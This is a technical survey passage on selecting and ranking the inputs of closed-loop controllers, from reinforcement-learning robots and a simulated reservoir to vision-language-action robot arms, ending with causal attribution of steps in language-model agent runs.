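Castelletti and colleagues tried the method on TiltOne, a two-wheeled robot 90 centimetres tall that must keep its balance. The thirteen candidate inputs were seven measurements, the last five motor commands and the current command. Using a thousand recorded steps, the method kept only the tilt angle, the previous command and the current command. The researchers then trained policies on these three inputs, on all thirteen, and on the set engineers usually choose, which contains the angle, its rate of change, the speed and the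 current command.

With plenty of data, all three policies kept the robot balanced well. With only 100 recorded steps, the policy with the selected inputs still kept it balanced, but under the other two it fell almost at once. The previous command was useful here because, with delays in the motors and sensors, an earlier command could still be affecting the robot. The same input had misled the imitation-learned policies, but training on the reward did not encourage the policy to repeat the previous command.

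The reward counted only tilt, so a robot that stayed upright while rolling across the room lost no reward. Because the method's recursion starts from the reward, it would keep speed only for its effect on tilt. A reward that omits part of the task can therefore lead the method to drop measurements the task needs.

A larger test simulated Tono Dam, a reservoir in Japan that can release water from different depths. The aim was to keep the outflow close to the temperature of the inflow. The simulation had 71 variables: 19 describing the state of the reservoir, 50 disturbances such as the weather, and 2 daily release decisions. Only three state variables helped explain the immediate reward. The recursion added three more, including the temperatures at 3 and 13 metres, the depths of the two releases.

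An expert also chose six state variables, four of which matched the method's. Castelletti and colleagues trained a policy on each set using simulations based on weather from 1995 to 2006, then tested both on 1991 to 1994. The average reward was −1.34 with the method's choice and −1.75 with the expert's. They compared only one expert's choice on one simulated reservoir, but they measured how well a policy trained on the chosen inputs performed, which is what a designer cares about.

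### A gradient ranking that worked on a walking robot

A simpler method that can also produce a good selection is to train a policy with every available input, rank the inputs by their effect on its actions, and train again with the top ones. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, did this for a simulated four-legged robot that learned to get up after a fall, trot and bound.

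The policies received nine kinds of signal, 64 numbers in all. They were the position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity of the body, the positions, velocities and torques of the joints, and the positions of the feet and their contact with the ground. Yu and colleagues ranked them by *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x̂ to the actual input x:

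$$G_i = (x_i - \hat{x}_i)\,\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\!\left(\hat{x} + \tfrac{k}{p}(x - \hat{x})\right)$$

F is the policy's action, the baseline was zero, and the path had p = 25 steps. Unlike the plain gradient, this average can still reflect slopes nearer the baseline when an action has levelled off. Yu and colleagues combined the scores over the whole movement and converted them to percentages.

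Joint positions, body orientation and the two body velocities accounted for about 80 per cent of the total importance. The ranking was stable across gait frequencies from 1 to 5 hertz and on ground with bumps of up to 3 centimetres. A ranking from one moment would have been less reliable, because orientation was the most important signal while the robot was rolling over, but joint positions became more important as it stood up.

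Yu and colleagues then trained new policies on fewer signals. The policies for getting up used only joint positions and orientation, those for trotting also used linear velocity, and those for bounding used all four signals. The trotting and bounding policies also kept a timing signal for the phase of each stride, which they had left out of the ranking. Performance is the average of five measures, such as speed, heading and joint torque, across ten test scenarios.

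| Skill | Inputs before | Inputs after | Performance, per cent of the full-input policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting up | 64 | 15 | 94.7 |
| Trotting | 66 | 20 | 99.1 |
| Bounding | 66 | 23 | 93.7 |

Policies trained on only the five low-ranked kinds of signal reached 11.7 per cent of the full-input policy's forward speed when trotting and 5.9 per cent when bounding. Using only the four selected signals, the robot also learned two new gaits, pacing at 0.46 metres per second and galloping at 1.57.

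So a score based on immediate actions picked a good set of inputs for a closed-loop task. Several features of the study made this easier. The score only had to separate four groups of signals from five others, so mistakes in the exact order hardly mattered. Many of the discarded signals were also redundant; the joint positions, for example, determine where the feet are relative to the body. Yu and colleagues found that, for the task of getting up, the selected signals were statistically related to all the others. They also retrained the policies, so the new networks could learn to extract from the remaining signals what the old networks had taken from the discarded signals.

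The policies with fewer inputs began their training runs from hand-designed poses typical of each skill, while the full-input policies began from random poses. This difference confounds the percentages, because better training may hide some of the loss from removing inputs.

The results for getting up also show that low-ranked inputs can still be useful. One policy trained on the five low-ranked signals did about as well as the others, though far fewer of the training attempts succeeded. Those signals evidently contained enough information for the task but were harder to learn from.

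A related criterion uses information flow instead of gradients. *Information-Theoretic State Variable Selection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests whether information passes from each state variable to the agent's actions during training, and proves that its algorithm removes only variables that don't affect the agent's final performance.

### Retraining as a test

Masking an input shows how an existing policy copes with a false reading. Retraining gives a new policy the chance to manage without that input, so it comes much closer to measuring the task's need. The difference between two trained policies is

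$$J(\hat\pi_{\text{all}}) - J(\hat\pi_{-i}) = \text{need}_i + e_{-i} - e_{\text{all}}$$

where each e is the amount by which a trained policy falls short of the best possible policy with the same inputs. Since a trained policy can't beat the best one, a good result after retraining proves that the smaller set is enough to achieve that return under the conditions tested. A bad result may mean only that training failed.

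The difference can even be negative if training with all the inputs goes badly. Among TiltOne's policies with 100 training steps, for example, the one with all thirteen inputs fell, so e_all was large. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) chose its agent's observations by comparing the training returns of several candidate sets, because too many observations can hinder learning as much as too few. That is sensible if the aim is a good policy from the available training, but it doesn't isolate the value of the information in the observations.

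The answer also depends on what kind of policy the designer retrains. Without its velocity sensor, the cart needs a policy with memory, which can estimate the velocity. With the original gains and this estimate, the steady spread in position is 8.5 metres, compared with 7.2 metres with the sensor. A designer who retrained only policies of the form u = −kp would conclude that the cart can't work without a velocity sensor.

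Failed training is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025), which trained policies directly on physical equipment, points out that training with a restricted set of observations may not reliably find an effective sequence of actions even when one exists. An extra sensor may therefore be worth having during training even if the finished controller doesn't need it. A common approach is to train a "teacher" with the extra measurements, then use it to train a policy that works from cameras alone.

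Which measurements a controller needs depends on how success is measured. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices* (2025) trained policies with eight sets of sensors for a spacecraft that flies around another one to inspect 99 points on its surface. With only position and velocity, the policy inspected every point in more than 75 per cent of runs and missed just one in the others. But it used about three times as much fuel as the policy that also received the angle of the Sun and a signal indicating where the uninspected points were.

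Removing several inputs at once needs its own test. If two probes are identical, retraining without one of them shows no loss, but removing both may ruin the controller. Trying every combination is rarely possible because nine kinds of signal have 512 subsets, and 64 separate readings have more than 10¹⁹. This is the best argument for a ranking that takes little compute, like the one Yu and colleagues used. It can suggest a small set of inputs after one round of training, and retraining can then test that set.

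Another way to save work is to train one policy that handles many sets of inputs, as de Haan and colleagues did with their switches. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) trains a network that accepts different layouts of eight sensors in a simulated flow, and then adjusts the sensor positions along with the policy. Of four starting layouts, two improved and two were already about as good as the method could find. When the sensors were shifted from their intended positions, the policies trained with this adjustment did better for all four layouts.

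## A robot arm: re-running the task against measuring the immediate action

Retraining tests which inputs a new policy could do without. To test a policy that is already trained, an engineer can replace an input and either measure how much the next action changes or re-run the task to the end. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) did both for a simulated robot arm on 30 tasks and checked which method's ranking of the inputs better predicted failure.

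### Policies that act in chunks

A *vision-language-action policy* is a network trained first on images and text, then on robot demonstrations to output motor commands. It receives camera images, a written instruction and often *joint readings*, which here means the robot's measurements of its own arm and gripper.

Kim and Park studied OpenVLA-OFT, a policy from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025). It was trained by imitation learning, so it could pick up shortcut inputs as the driving policies did. After each observation it outputs an *action chunk*, here eight consecutive movements, and the arm carries out all eight before the next observation. A one-step score for this policy therefore measures the change in a whole chunk.

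The tasks come from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm moves household objects, such as putting a bowl on a plate. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1 per cent of runs with a camera facing the scene, a camera on the wrist, joint readings and the instruction. A version trained with only the scene camera and the instruction reached 95.3 per cent. The tasks therefore hardly need the wrist camera or the joint readings, but a policy trained with all four inputs may still depend on them.

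Kim and colleagues point out that an instruction may matter only at certain moments. A robot told to scoop raisins into a bowl needs the word "raisins" when it has picked up the spoon and must choose between ingredients. Averaging an importance score over the whole run could hide this.

### Dividing a run into phases

Kim and Park start by recording one successful run of each task and looking for points where the arm's behaviour changes. They scale each part of the action, such as the gripper command, by its standard deviation. For each candidate time they then compute

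$$C = \sqrt{\frac{n_L\,n_R}{n_L+n_R}}\;\bigl|\text{mean before} - \text{mean after}\bigr|$$

where n_L and n_R are the numbers of steps before and after that time. If the gripper is open for 40 steps and closed for the next 40, the scaled command changes by 2 and C is about 8.9, well above their threshold of 5. They merge changes that happen close together and shift each one to the nearest moment when the policy receives a new observation. This divides the runs into three to six phases.

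Pairing each phase with each of the four inputs gives 12 to 24 *blocks*, such as "the wrist camera in phase 2". Removing a block means replacing its input throughout that phase with an average camera image, the average joint readings or an empty instruction.

They then run the task again from the same starting position. The policy receives fresh observations at every step, so if removing the wrist image makes the gripper miss the bowl, later images show the bowl still on the table. Replaying the original images would hide that consequence.

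The value of a set S of intact blocks is the probability of success,

$$V(S) = \mathbb{E}[Y], \qquad Y = 1 \text{ for success and } 0 \text{ for failure}$$

and each block's score is its Shapley value. To estimate it, Kim and Park draw 128 random orders of the blocks. For each order they begin with every block replaced, restore the blocks one at a time, and run the task after each step. A block's score is the average change in success when it returns. Beechey and colleagues' outcome scores hide inputs either in a single state or in all of them, whereas a block covers one stretch of a run.

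In small artificial games with known Shapley values, estimates from 128 orders had an average error below 0.03 and a rank correlation above 0.89 with the exact values.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Kim and Park compared this ranking with four others. *Leave-one-out* replaces only one block and re-runs the task. The immediate-action score replaces a block and measures how much the next actions change, without carrying them out. A restricted version of the Shapley method varies only the four inputs of one phase. The last ranking is random.

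A *deletion test* replaces the top-ranked blocks and measures how much success drops. An *insertion test* starts with every block replaced, restores only the top-ranked ones and measures how much success returns. Both tests ran the whole task with one to five selected blocks. The table gives the combined scores with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Higher scores are better.

| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
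|---|---|---|
| Full Shapley method | 0.810 (0.746 to 0.861) | 0.104 (0.050 to 0.163) |
| Shapley within one phase | 0.796 (0.743 to 0.846) | 0.082 (0.035 to 0.144) |
| Leave-one-out | 0.780 (0.697 to 0.851) | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035) |
| Immediate change in action | 0.670 (0.548 to 0.777) | 0.030 (0.002 to 0.062) |
| Random | 0.278 (0.228 to 0.325) | 0.005 (0.001 to 0.009) |

On the deletion test, the immediate-action score covers about three quarters of the distance from the random ranking to the full method, so it is still useful. Leave-one-out, which re-runs the task but does not average over many combinations of blocks, covers 94 per cent. Re-running the task accounts for 0.110 of the 0.140 gap between the action score and the full method, and averaging accounts for the remaining 0.030.

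Some of these differences are statistically uncertain. The intervals for the full method and the action score overlap, but the tasks differ in difficulty, so comparing the two methods within each task is more informative. That comparison favours the full method on both tests, with intervals that exclude zero. The full method has no clear advantage over leave-one-out on deletion, or over the one-phase version on either test. The difference of 0.110 between leave-one-out and the action score is also uncertain, because their intervals overlap and Kim and Park give no within-task comparison of those two. The results suggest, but don't prove, that re-running the task accounts for most of the gain.

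Averaging over combinations helps more on the insertion test, where the full method clearly beats leave-one-out. Leave-one-out gives two interchangeable blocks a score of zero each, as it does with duplicate sensors, and it cannot identify a small set of blocks that is enough on its own. But insertion scores are low for every ranking, because at most five of the 12 to 24 blocks are intact and the arm nearly always fails, so Kim and Park use this test only to compare rankings.

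The deletion test also favours the scores from re-running, because it uses the same stand-ins and the same measure of success as they do. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict failures with those stand-ins. Rankings computed with grey, blurred or noisy images correlated at 0.73 to 0.82 with each other and with the original ranking, so the choice of stand-in changes the order of the blocks but leaves it broadly similar.

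### Faults with little immediate effect

An immediate-action score can miss a serious fault, such as a frozen camera. At the moment the camera freezes, the stored image is identical to the true one, so the action doesn't change. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared frozen and black camera images in two other policies, π0.5 and GR00T. They measured how closely the direction of the arm's commands matched an undisturbed run, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The wrist-camera results below are for policies with joint readings.

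| Policy and fault | Match in the first 20 steps | Match in steps 50 to 79 | Success, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, black image | 0.99 | 0.74 | 13.1 |
| π0.5, frozen image | 1.00 | −0.10 | 3.6 |
| GR00T, black image | 0.98 | 0.76 | 12.2 |
| GR00T, frozen image | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.0 |

Without a fault, the two policies succeeded in 93.1 and 98.7 per cent of runs. For the first second or so, both faults seem almost harmless, and freezing seems slightly milder. But freezing causes more failures because the arm keeps moving while the image stays the same. The later mismatch includes the effect of the arm being in a different place, which is part of the damage that an immediate-action score leaves out.

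This experiment shows that the damage from losing a camera depends on how the camera fails and which outcome you measure. In one set of runs with π0.5, the arm succeeded 21.3 per cent of the time when the wrist image was black and never when it was frozen. It displaced other objects in 5.3 per cent of runs with the black image and 42.7 per cent with the frozen one. Because the experiment compares two replacements for the same input, it doesn't show that an action score would put two inputs in the wrong order.

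An open-loop test can also make an essential input look redundant. *Let It Be Simple* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a small policy with a version that had no joint readings. On recorded demonstrations, the version without them made errors 0.93 to 1.03 times as large as the full policy's. When the policies controlled the arm, removing the joint readings reduced success from 99.6 to 18.2 per cent on tasks with different objects and from 85.2 to 2.0 per cent on long tasks.

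Chen and colleagues restarted some of these failed runs from just before the grasp to test whether the arm could still have recovered. The full policy completed 94.4 per cent of the restarts, and the version without joint readings completed 5.6 per cent. Recovery was therefore still possible, so the missing readings mattered during the grasp as well as on the way there.

Suh and colleagues found that versions of π0.5 and GR00T trained without joint readings succeeded in 94.4 and 97.1 per cent of runs with working cameras, respectively. So the dependence that Chen and colleagues found comes from their policy and its training, and doesn't show that the tasks require joint readings.

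### When each input matters

Kim and Park found that the most important input changed at least once between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. On tasks that vary the layout, the wrist camera mattered most early on, and the joint readings became more important later. On tasks that vary the object, importance shifted from the wrist camera to the scene camera. On tasks that vary the goal, the instruction was important at the start, followed by the wrist camera and the joint readings.

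Some of these changes may be small. Inputs that tie for the highest score all count as leaders, and in 55 of the 92 changes at least one leader stayed the same. Inputs with nearly equal scores could also swap places by chance, because each score is estimated from 128 random orders and has some error.

Tests on other policies support the broad pattern. In LIBERO's goal tasks, the scene looks the same whatever the goal, so only the instruction identifies the goal. Chen and colleagues found that removing the instruction cut their policy's success rate from 96.8 to 8.8 per cent on these tasks, but only from 99.6 to 97.2 per cent on the object tasks.

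Suh and colleagues started some camera faults only after the gripper had closed. π0.5 failed every time when the wrist camera was frozen from the start, but succeeded in 69.3 per cent of runs when it froze after the gripper closed. When the scene camera froze at that later stage, π0.5 succeeded in only 6.7 per cent of runs, presumably because the arm still needs that camera to find where to put the object. *IMPACT-VLA*'s phases can separate these uses of the two cameras, while a score for a whole run would combine them.

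Imitation training may not teach a policy to use each input as much as each stage of the task requires. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) argues that joint readings make the training error easy to reduce, so a policy can rely on them and learn too little from its cameras.

### Later inputs that make up for earlier ones

An input late in the run may matter more when an earlier one is missing. For an early block i and a later block j, Kim and Park measure

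$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\bigl(V(S\cup\{i,j\}) - V(S\cup\{i\})\bigr) - \bigl(V(S\cup\{j\}) - V(S)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

which is how much j adds to success when i is intact, minus how much it adds when i is missing, averaged over different sets S of other intact blocks. If either block is enough for success, the result is −1. If success requires both, it is +1.

Kim and Park found 1,046 pairs with negative values, which mean that the later block adds more to success when the early block is missing. In these pairs, the later block added an average of 2.5 percentage points when the early block was intact and 8.2 points when it was missing, about 3.3 times as much. Selecting pairs with negative values guaranteed an increase, so only its size is informative.

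The measured compensation is probably too large as well. Kim and Park repeated the measurement on the strongest pairs in each task, using new combinations of blocks. The 38 negative pairs among them averaged −0.066, hardly stronger than the −0.057 average for all 1,046 pairs in the original runs. The strongest pairs should have been much stronger than average, so chance had probably exaggerated some of the original values. The new interval, from −0.106 to −0.029, still excludes zero, so some compensation is real.

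The evidence is stronger for inputs that work together. In the repeat measurement, 52 positive pairs averaged +0.182. The strongest combination was an early wrist image with later joint readings, perhaps because readings that help the arm carry an object are of little use if the arm never picked it up.

Kim and Park also checked whether the arm returned to its original path after losing an early input by comparing the gripper's position with its position in the successful reference run. They counted a later block as restoring success if it contributed more to success after the early loss than it normally did.

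| Type of pair | Path recovered, per cent | Success recovered, per cent | Both, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, or redundant | 22.9 | 81.3 | 18.8 |
| Positive, or complementary | 20.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Control pairs with values near zero | 50.0 | 18.8 | 6.3 |

In 62.5 per cent of the redundant cases, the arm succeeded at the task again without returning to its original path. It can put the bowl on the plate by a different route, and comparing its actions or positions with the original run makes this detour look like damage. Path recovery can also mislead in the opposite direction, because it was most common in the control pairs, usually without any sign that the later input had compensated for the early loss.

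The 81.3 per cent figure should also be interpreted cautiously, because the test for recovered success is closely related to the value used to select the pairs. Kim and Park therefore treat the result as compensation in one context, with all the other inputs intact. They also compare positions at fixed times, so an arm that follows the same route slightly late can count as not having recovered its path.

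One input can compensate for another only if it contains the missing information. Suh and colleagues edited parts of the camera images without changing the physical scene. When they hid the robot's arm and the palm of its gripper from the scene camera, π0.5's success rate was 18.7 per cent without joint readings and 63.3 per cent with them. When they hid the objects from the wrist camera, the success rate was 2.7 per cent with or without joint readings. The scene camera still showed the objects, but the policy did not use that view effectively.

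### A gradient score with both kinds of test

GRAF-VLA, a gradient method, computes its scores without re-running anything. Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, apply it to Evo-1, a policy that starts with random numbers and refines them into a series of actions over 32 steps. At each step, the network gives *attention weights* to parts of its input, which control how much each part contributes to the calculation. GRAF-VLA multiplies these weights A by their gradients G and keeps the positive results:

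$$\Gamma = \max(0,\; G \odot A)$$

The method combines the results across the network's layers and the 32 steps to produce a map of important image regions and scores for words and joint readings. It is a one-step score because it explains the actions that follow a single observation.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the image maps on single observations and in full runs, and compared them with AGVP, which averages attention weights without using gradients. In the single-observation test, they masked the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how much the planned actions changed, while the robot continued with its normal actions. In the full-run test, the robot carried out the actions planned from the masked image, and they used each method to choose new regions to mask at every observation.

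On Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks with one camera, masking AGVP's regions changed the immediate actions more, but masking GRAF-VLA's regions caused more failures in full runs. AGVP's effect on the actions was larger at every masking level from 20 to 80 per cent; at 40 per cent, the distance was 19.03 for AGVP and 18.05 for GRAF-VLA. The table shows success in full runs, with two versions of AGVP.

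| Image regions | Random, per cent | AGVP, early layers, per cent | AGVP, all layers, per cent | GRAF-VLA, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 per cent masked (lower is better) | 65.8 | 35.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Top 30 per cent masked (lower is better) | 49.2 | 17.0 | 30.6 | 6.6 |
| Only top 10 per cent kept (higher is better) | 7.0 | 11.8 | 6.6 | 22.2 |
| Only top 30 per cent kept (higher is better) | 12.6 | 22.8 | 9.0 | 47.8 |

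Someone who relied on the single-observation test would have chosen the map that was worse at identifying the regions the task depended on. However, Agrawal and colleagues had tuned GRAF-VLA's settings using success in full runs, with different random seeds, but left AGVP at its published settings. That tuning may explain part of the reversal.

The results on LIBERO were mixed. When the 10 per cent of image regions that each method ranked highest were masked, the success rate was 41.5 per cent for the early-layer version of AGVP and 59.5 per cent for GRAF-VLA, so AGVP had found the more important regions. When only the top 70 per cent were kept, GRAF-VLA did better, with 86.0 per cent success against AGVP's 80.8 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that LIBERO's second camera may compensate for regions missing from the other view.

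These results show that a one-step score can find image regions whose loss ruins a whole run. The tests masked only image regions, so they don't show whether GRAF-VLA ranks cameras, instructions and joint readings correctly against each other.

### Cost and limits of re-running

*IMPACT-VLA* needs L(N + 1) runs for each type of stand-in, where L is the number of random orders and N is the number of blocks. A task with 24 blocks takes 3,200 runs at 128 orders, compared with 16.8 million to try every set of blocks once. Covering the 30 tasks with four types of stand-in still takes about 310,000 runs, before any tests of interactions. Leave-one-out also needs N + 1 runs for each repetition, so it saves time only if it needs fewer than L repetitions. GRAF-VLA needs one backward pass through the network for each observation.

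Kim and Park tested one policy in simulation, and another policy may use different inputs for the same tasks. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) masked parts of the camera images during full runs. Hiding the target object lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by an average of 60 percentage points. The original OpenVLA's success fell by 48 points when they hid the object, but by 69 when they hid the robot.

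The phase boundaries for each task come from a single successful run and stay at the same times in every run. If the arm misses its first grasp, it may still be reaching for the object when the carrying phase begins. Removing the wrist camera "while carrying" would then remove it during a second attempt to grasp. Suh and colleagues started the fault when the gripper closed, which ties it more closely to what the arm is doing, although their trigger could also fire when the gripper closed on nothing.

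Suh and colleagues provide some evidence from real hardware. They ran π0.5 on a robot arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials for each condition. It succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, in nine when the scene camera's image was black, and in five when that image was frozen. It failed every trial when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen.

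## Language-model agents: steps that act through later steps

A language-model agent handles a request in steps. The model writes a tool call, such as a search or a database query, software runs it, and the result is added to the text the model reads before its next step. This is a closed loop because each call changes what the agent observes afterwards. *Run, Read Back, Refine* (2026) measured how much the returned information matters to agents that write and run scripts for chip-design software. With the model and tools unchanged, success was lowest when the agent could run code but saw no result, higher when it learned only whether the code had passed, and highest when it saw the full output.

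For a language-model agent, the things to rank are usually steps and tools instead of sensors. When an agent does something wrong, such as giving a customer a refund they weren't entitled to, its developer wants to know which step was responsible. The step that issued the refund may only have carried out an earlier decision.

### Direct, mediated and total effects

The *total effect* of a step is the change in the outcome when we change that step and let all later steps respond. The *direct effect* is the change when we force every later step to repeat its recorded action. The *mediated effect* is the difference between them, which comes from what the later steps did differently:

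$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{mediated effect}$$

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) estimates total effects by re-running the agent. The method can re-draw a step (have the model choose it again), force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or swap the model. To score a step, Shah keeps everything before it, re-draws the step and lets the agent continue to the end, and repeats this many times. The score is the average outcome of these runs minus the outcome of the recorded run.

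Shah points out that an early, irrelevant step can get a large score, because re-running from that step also re-draws the important step that comes later. Shah proposes blaming the latest step whose score is clearly different from zero, because that was the last point at which a new decision could have changed the outcome.

### A four-step chain with known causes

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, builds on Shah's work and shows how serious this flaw can be. The example is a planted chain, meaning that Mahale designed its causes and so knows the right answer. Steps a₀, a₁ and a₂ each take the value 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only a₁, a retrieval, affects anything later. The last step, a₃, is a tool call that copies the retrieval with probability 0.9 (the chain's *fidelity*) and otherwise does the opposite. The outcome is

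$$y = 0.5\,a_1 + 0.5\,a_3$$

where the 0.5 in front of a₁ is the retrieval's *direct weight*.

In the recorded run, the four steps were 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1. If we re-draw the retrieval and the tool call, the average outcome falls to 0.5 and the retrieval scores −0.50. Re-running from a₀ also re-draws both, so the inert first step scores −0.50 too. Mahale proves that these two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so no threshold on their size can separate the two steps.

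Mahale instead holds later randomness fixed. Each later step reuses its original random draw, so its action changes only if something it depends on has changed. Changing a₀ then has no effect, so its score is 0. Changing the retrieval to 0 makes the tool call copy the 0, which lowers the outcome from 1 to 0. Half of the re-draws change the retrieval to 0, so its score is −0.50. If the retrieval changes but we force the tool call to stay at 1, the outcome falls only to 0.5. The direct effect is therefore −0.25, and the other −0.25 is mediated by the tool call.

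### Changing the baseline

Fresh randomness does not have to produce the false score for a₀. The re-runs average over the luck of the later steps, but the recorded run contains one particular piece of luck, so the comparison mixes the two. A matched baseline also re-draws the later steps but holds the step under study at its recorded action:

$$M_k = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid \text{step } k \text{ re-drawn}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid \text{step } k \text{ held}\,]$$

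Both averages keep the steps before k as recorded and re-draw the steps after it. Mahale does not compute this score, but it is easy to work out. The average outcome is 0.5 whether we hold a₀ or re-draw it, so the effect of a₀ is 0. If we hold the retrieval at 1, the tool call copies it nine times in ten and the average is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If we re-draw the retrieval, the average is 0.5, so its effect is 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45.

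| Step | Fresh randomness, against the recorded run | Fixed randomness | Direct effect | Fresh randomness, matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀, inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| a₂, inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If we have already re-run the agent from every step, we can compute the matched scores without extra runs. Re-running from one step holds the step before it fixed and re-draws everything else, which is the baseline for scoring the earlier step. A step's matched score is therefore its entry in the first column of numbers minus the entry below. This gives −0.50 − (−0.50) = 0 for a₀ and −0.50 − (−0.05) = −0.45 for the retrieval.

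Equivalently, a step's score against the recorded run is its own matched effect plus the matched effects of all later steps. The terms cancel as they do in the performance difference identity, and M_k is the negative of the recorded action's advantage.

So the false −0.50 comes entirely from the choice of baseline. Fixing the randomness still shows whether this particular run would have ended differently, which is a narrower question. In this run the tool call was going to copy the retrieval, so the effect is −0.50. The −0.45 accounts for the one time in ten when the tool call would not have copied it.

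*Thought Anchors* (2025) already used a matched baseline. It scores each sentence in a model's written reasoning by comparing 100 continuations that keep the sentence with 100 in which the model writes that part again.

### Zero scores for steps that matter

In one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. The recorded run might then have a₁ = 1, a₃ = 0 and an outcome of 0.5. With the randomness fixed, the tool call still does the opposite of the retrieval, so changing a₁ to 0 changes a₃ to 1 and the outcome stays at 0.5. The retrieval's total effect is zero because a direct effect of −0.25 cancels a mediated effect of +0.25.

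The zero is correct for that run, which would have ended the same way. But it does not mean that the retrieval had no influence or that the agent could do without it. The matched score is still 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45, because it averages over what the tool call might have done. The exact cancellation also depends on the equal weights. With a direct weight of 0.6, the total effect on this run would be −0.10.

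A step can also score zero because re-drawing it always returns the same action. For example, if the tool call always copied the retrieval, all four methods in the table would give it a score of zero. Mahale therefore advises checking how often re-drawing a step changed its action before interpreting a zero. Forcing a different action also avoids the problem.

Direct effects share a weakness with masking because both can depend on unlikely combinations. When we change the retrieval to 0 but hold the tool call at 1, we assume a choice that this agent would make only one time in ten.

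The mediated share of a step's effect is also misleading when its direct and mediated effects oppose each other. For example, a retrieved document might directly support approving a loan but also prompt a later check that counts against it. In a version of the chain with opposing effects, Mahale finds a total effect of +0.30, made up of −0.10 direct and +0.40 mediated, so the mediated "share" would be 133 per cent.

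### Which step to blame

Mahale compared Shah's rule with one that selects the step with the largest effect under fixed randomness. Over 60 simulated runs of the chain, Shah's rule always identified the tool call, while the other rule identified the retrieval in 52. In the remaining eight, the tool call had inverted the retrieval. Mahale considers both answers defensible. Shah's rule finds where the outcome became settled, which is a sensible place for a last check. The other rule finds the step whose action made the difference, which is usually the one to improve.

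Some failures need two mistakes, and Shah uses Shapley values to divide the blame. Here v(S) is the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the agent re-draws the rest. In Shah's test, a three-step run ends badly only if both of two steps go wrong. The exact total to be divided is 0.91, which corresponds to a 30 per cent chance that a re-drawn step goes wrong again. The probability of a bad outcome is then 0.09 with neither step held, 0.3 with one held and 1 with both, so each step's Shapley value is

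$$\phi = \tfrac12(0.3 - 0.09) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.3) = 0.455$$

Shah's estimates from random orderings were 0.44 and 0.45, with about 0 for the step that played no part.

Re-running from each step and comparing with the recorded run would instead give reductions of 0.91 for the earlier mistake and 0.7 for the later one, which add up to far more than the total. The matched baseline gives 0.21 and 0.7, which add up to the total, but the later mistake gets most of the blame only because it came later. The matched baseline corrects the false score of an inert step but does not divide blame evenly between steps that fail together.

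### Re-running working agents

The proofs about the four-step chain apply to a structure that Mahale designed. Mahale also planned to test on a live system whether ordinary activity logs identify the steps that caused a decision, but had no suitable system and did not run the experiment. Shah's numerical tests also used synthetic models, and the demonstrations used mock tools. Several other studies from 2026, however, re-ran working agents.

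Holding randomness fixed is harder for a language model than for the chain. The model draws each word, or part of a word, from a probability distribution that depends on all the preceding text. If the text changes, the same random number can select a different word. In one of Mahale's calculations, with two similar distributions over 32 words, the best possible method made 82 per cent of draws agree, while reusing the same random number made 41 per cent agree. With 100,000 words and a similar difference between the distributions, agreement from reusing the number could fall below 1 per cent. The distributions were artificial, not the output of a real model.

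*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) presents a workable method for agents that answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The method adds a random bonus to the score of each possible next word and chooses the word with the highest total. The bonuses depend on the turn and line, so later turns reuse the right bonuses even if an earlier turn has become longer. The search engine and the grader are deterministic, so the model's choices are the only source of randomness.

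Compared with re-runs that used fresh randomness, this reduced the share of decisions credited with the wrong sign from 21.7 to 6.9 per cent. Surio and colleagues then used the credits to train a small model. Averaged over seven test sets, it answered 42.7 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 40.3 per cent when trained with fresh-randomness credits and the same amount of generated text. VinePPO, an earlier method that uses a matched baseline, reached 40.8 per cent but generated nearly twice as much text.

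Fixing the randomness also helped when researchers changed the user's request instead of a step. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) examined what an agent configuring a simulated mobile network would have done, and with what results, if the operator had worded the request differently under the same network conditions. Reusing the model's random draws and inferring the conditions from the original run gave an average error of 0.15 in predicted data throughput, compared with 0.28 for running the system again with the new request.

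### Tools that act and inform

Removing a tool and re-running the agent measures the tool's effect on the whole run, but that single number can hide two opposing effects. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by writing database queries. One of its tools translated business terms such as "revenue" into a query, which also revealed the real names of the tables and columns. Removing the tool therefore took away both the translation and the agent's only direct way to see those names.

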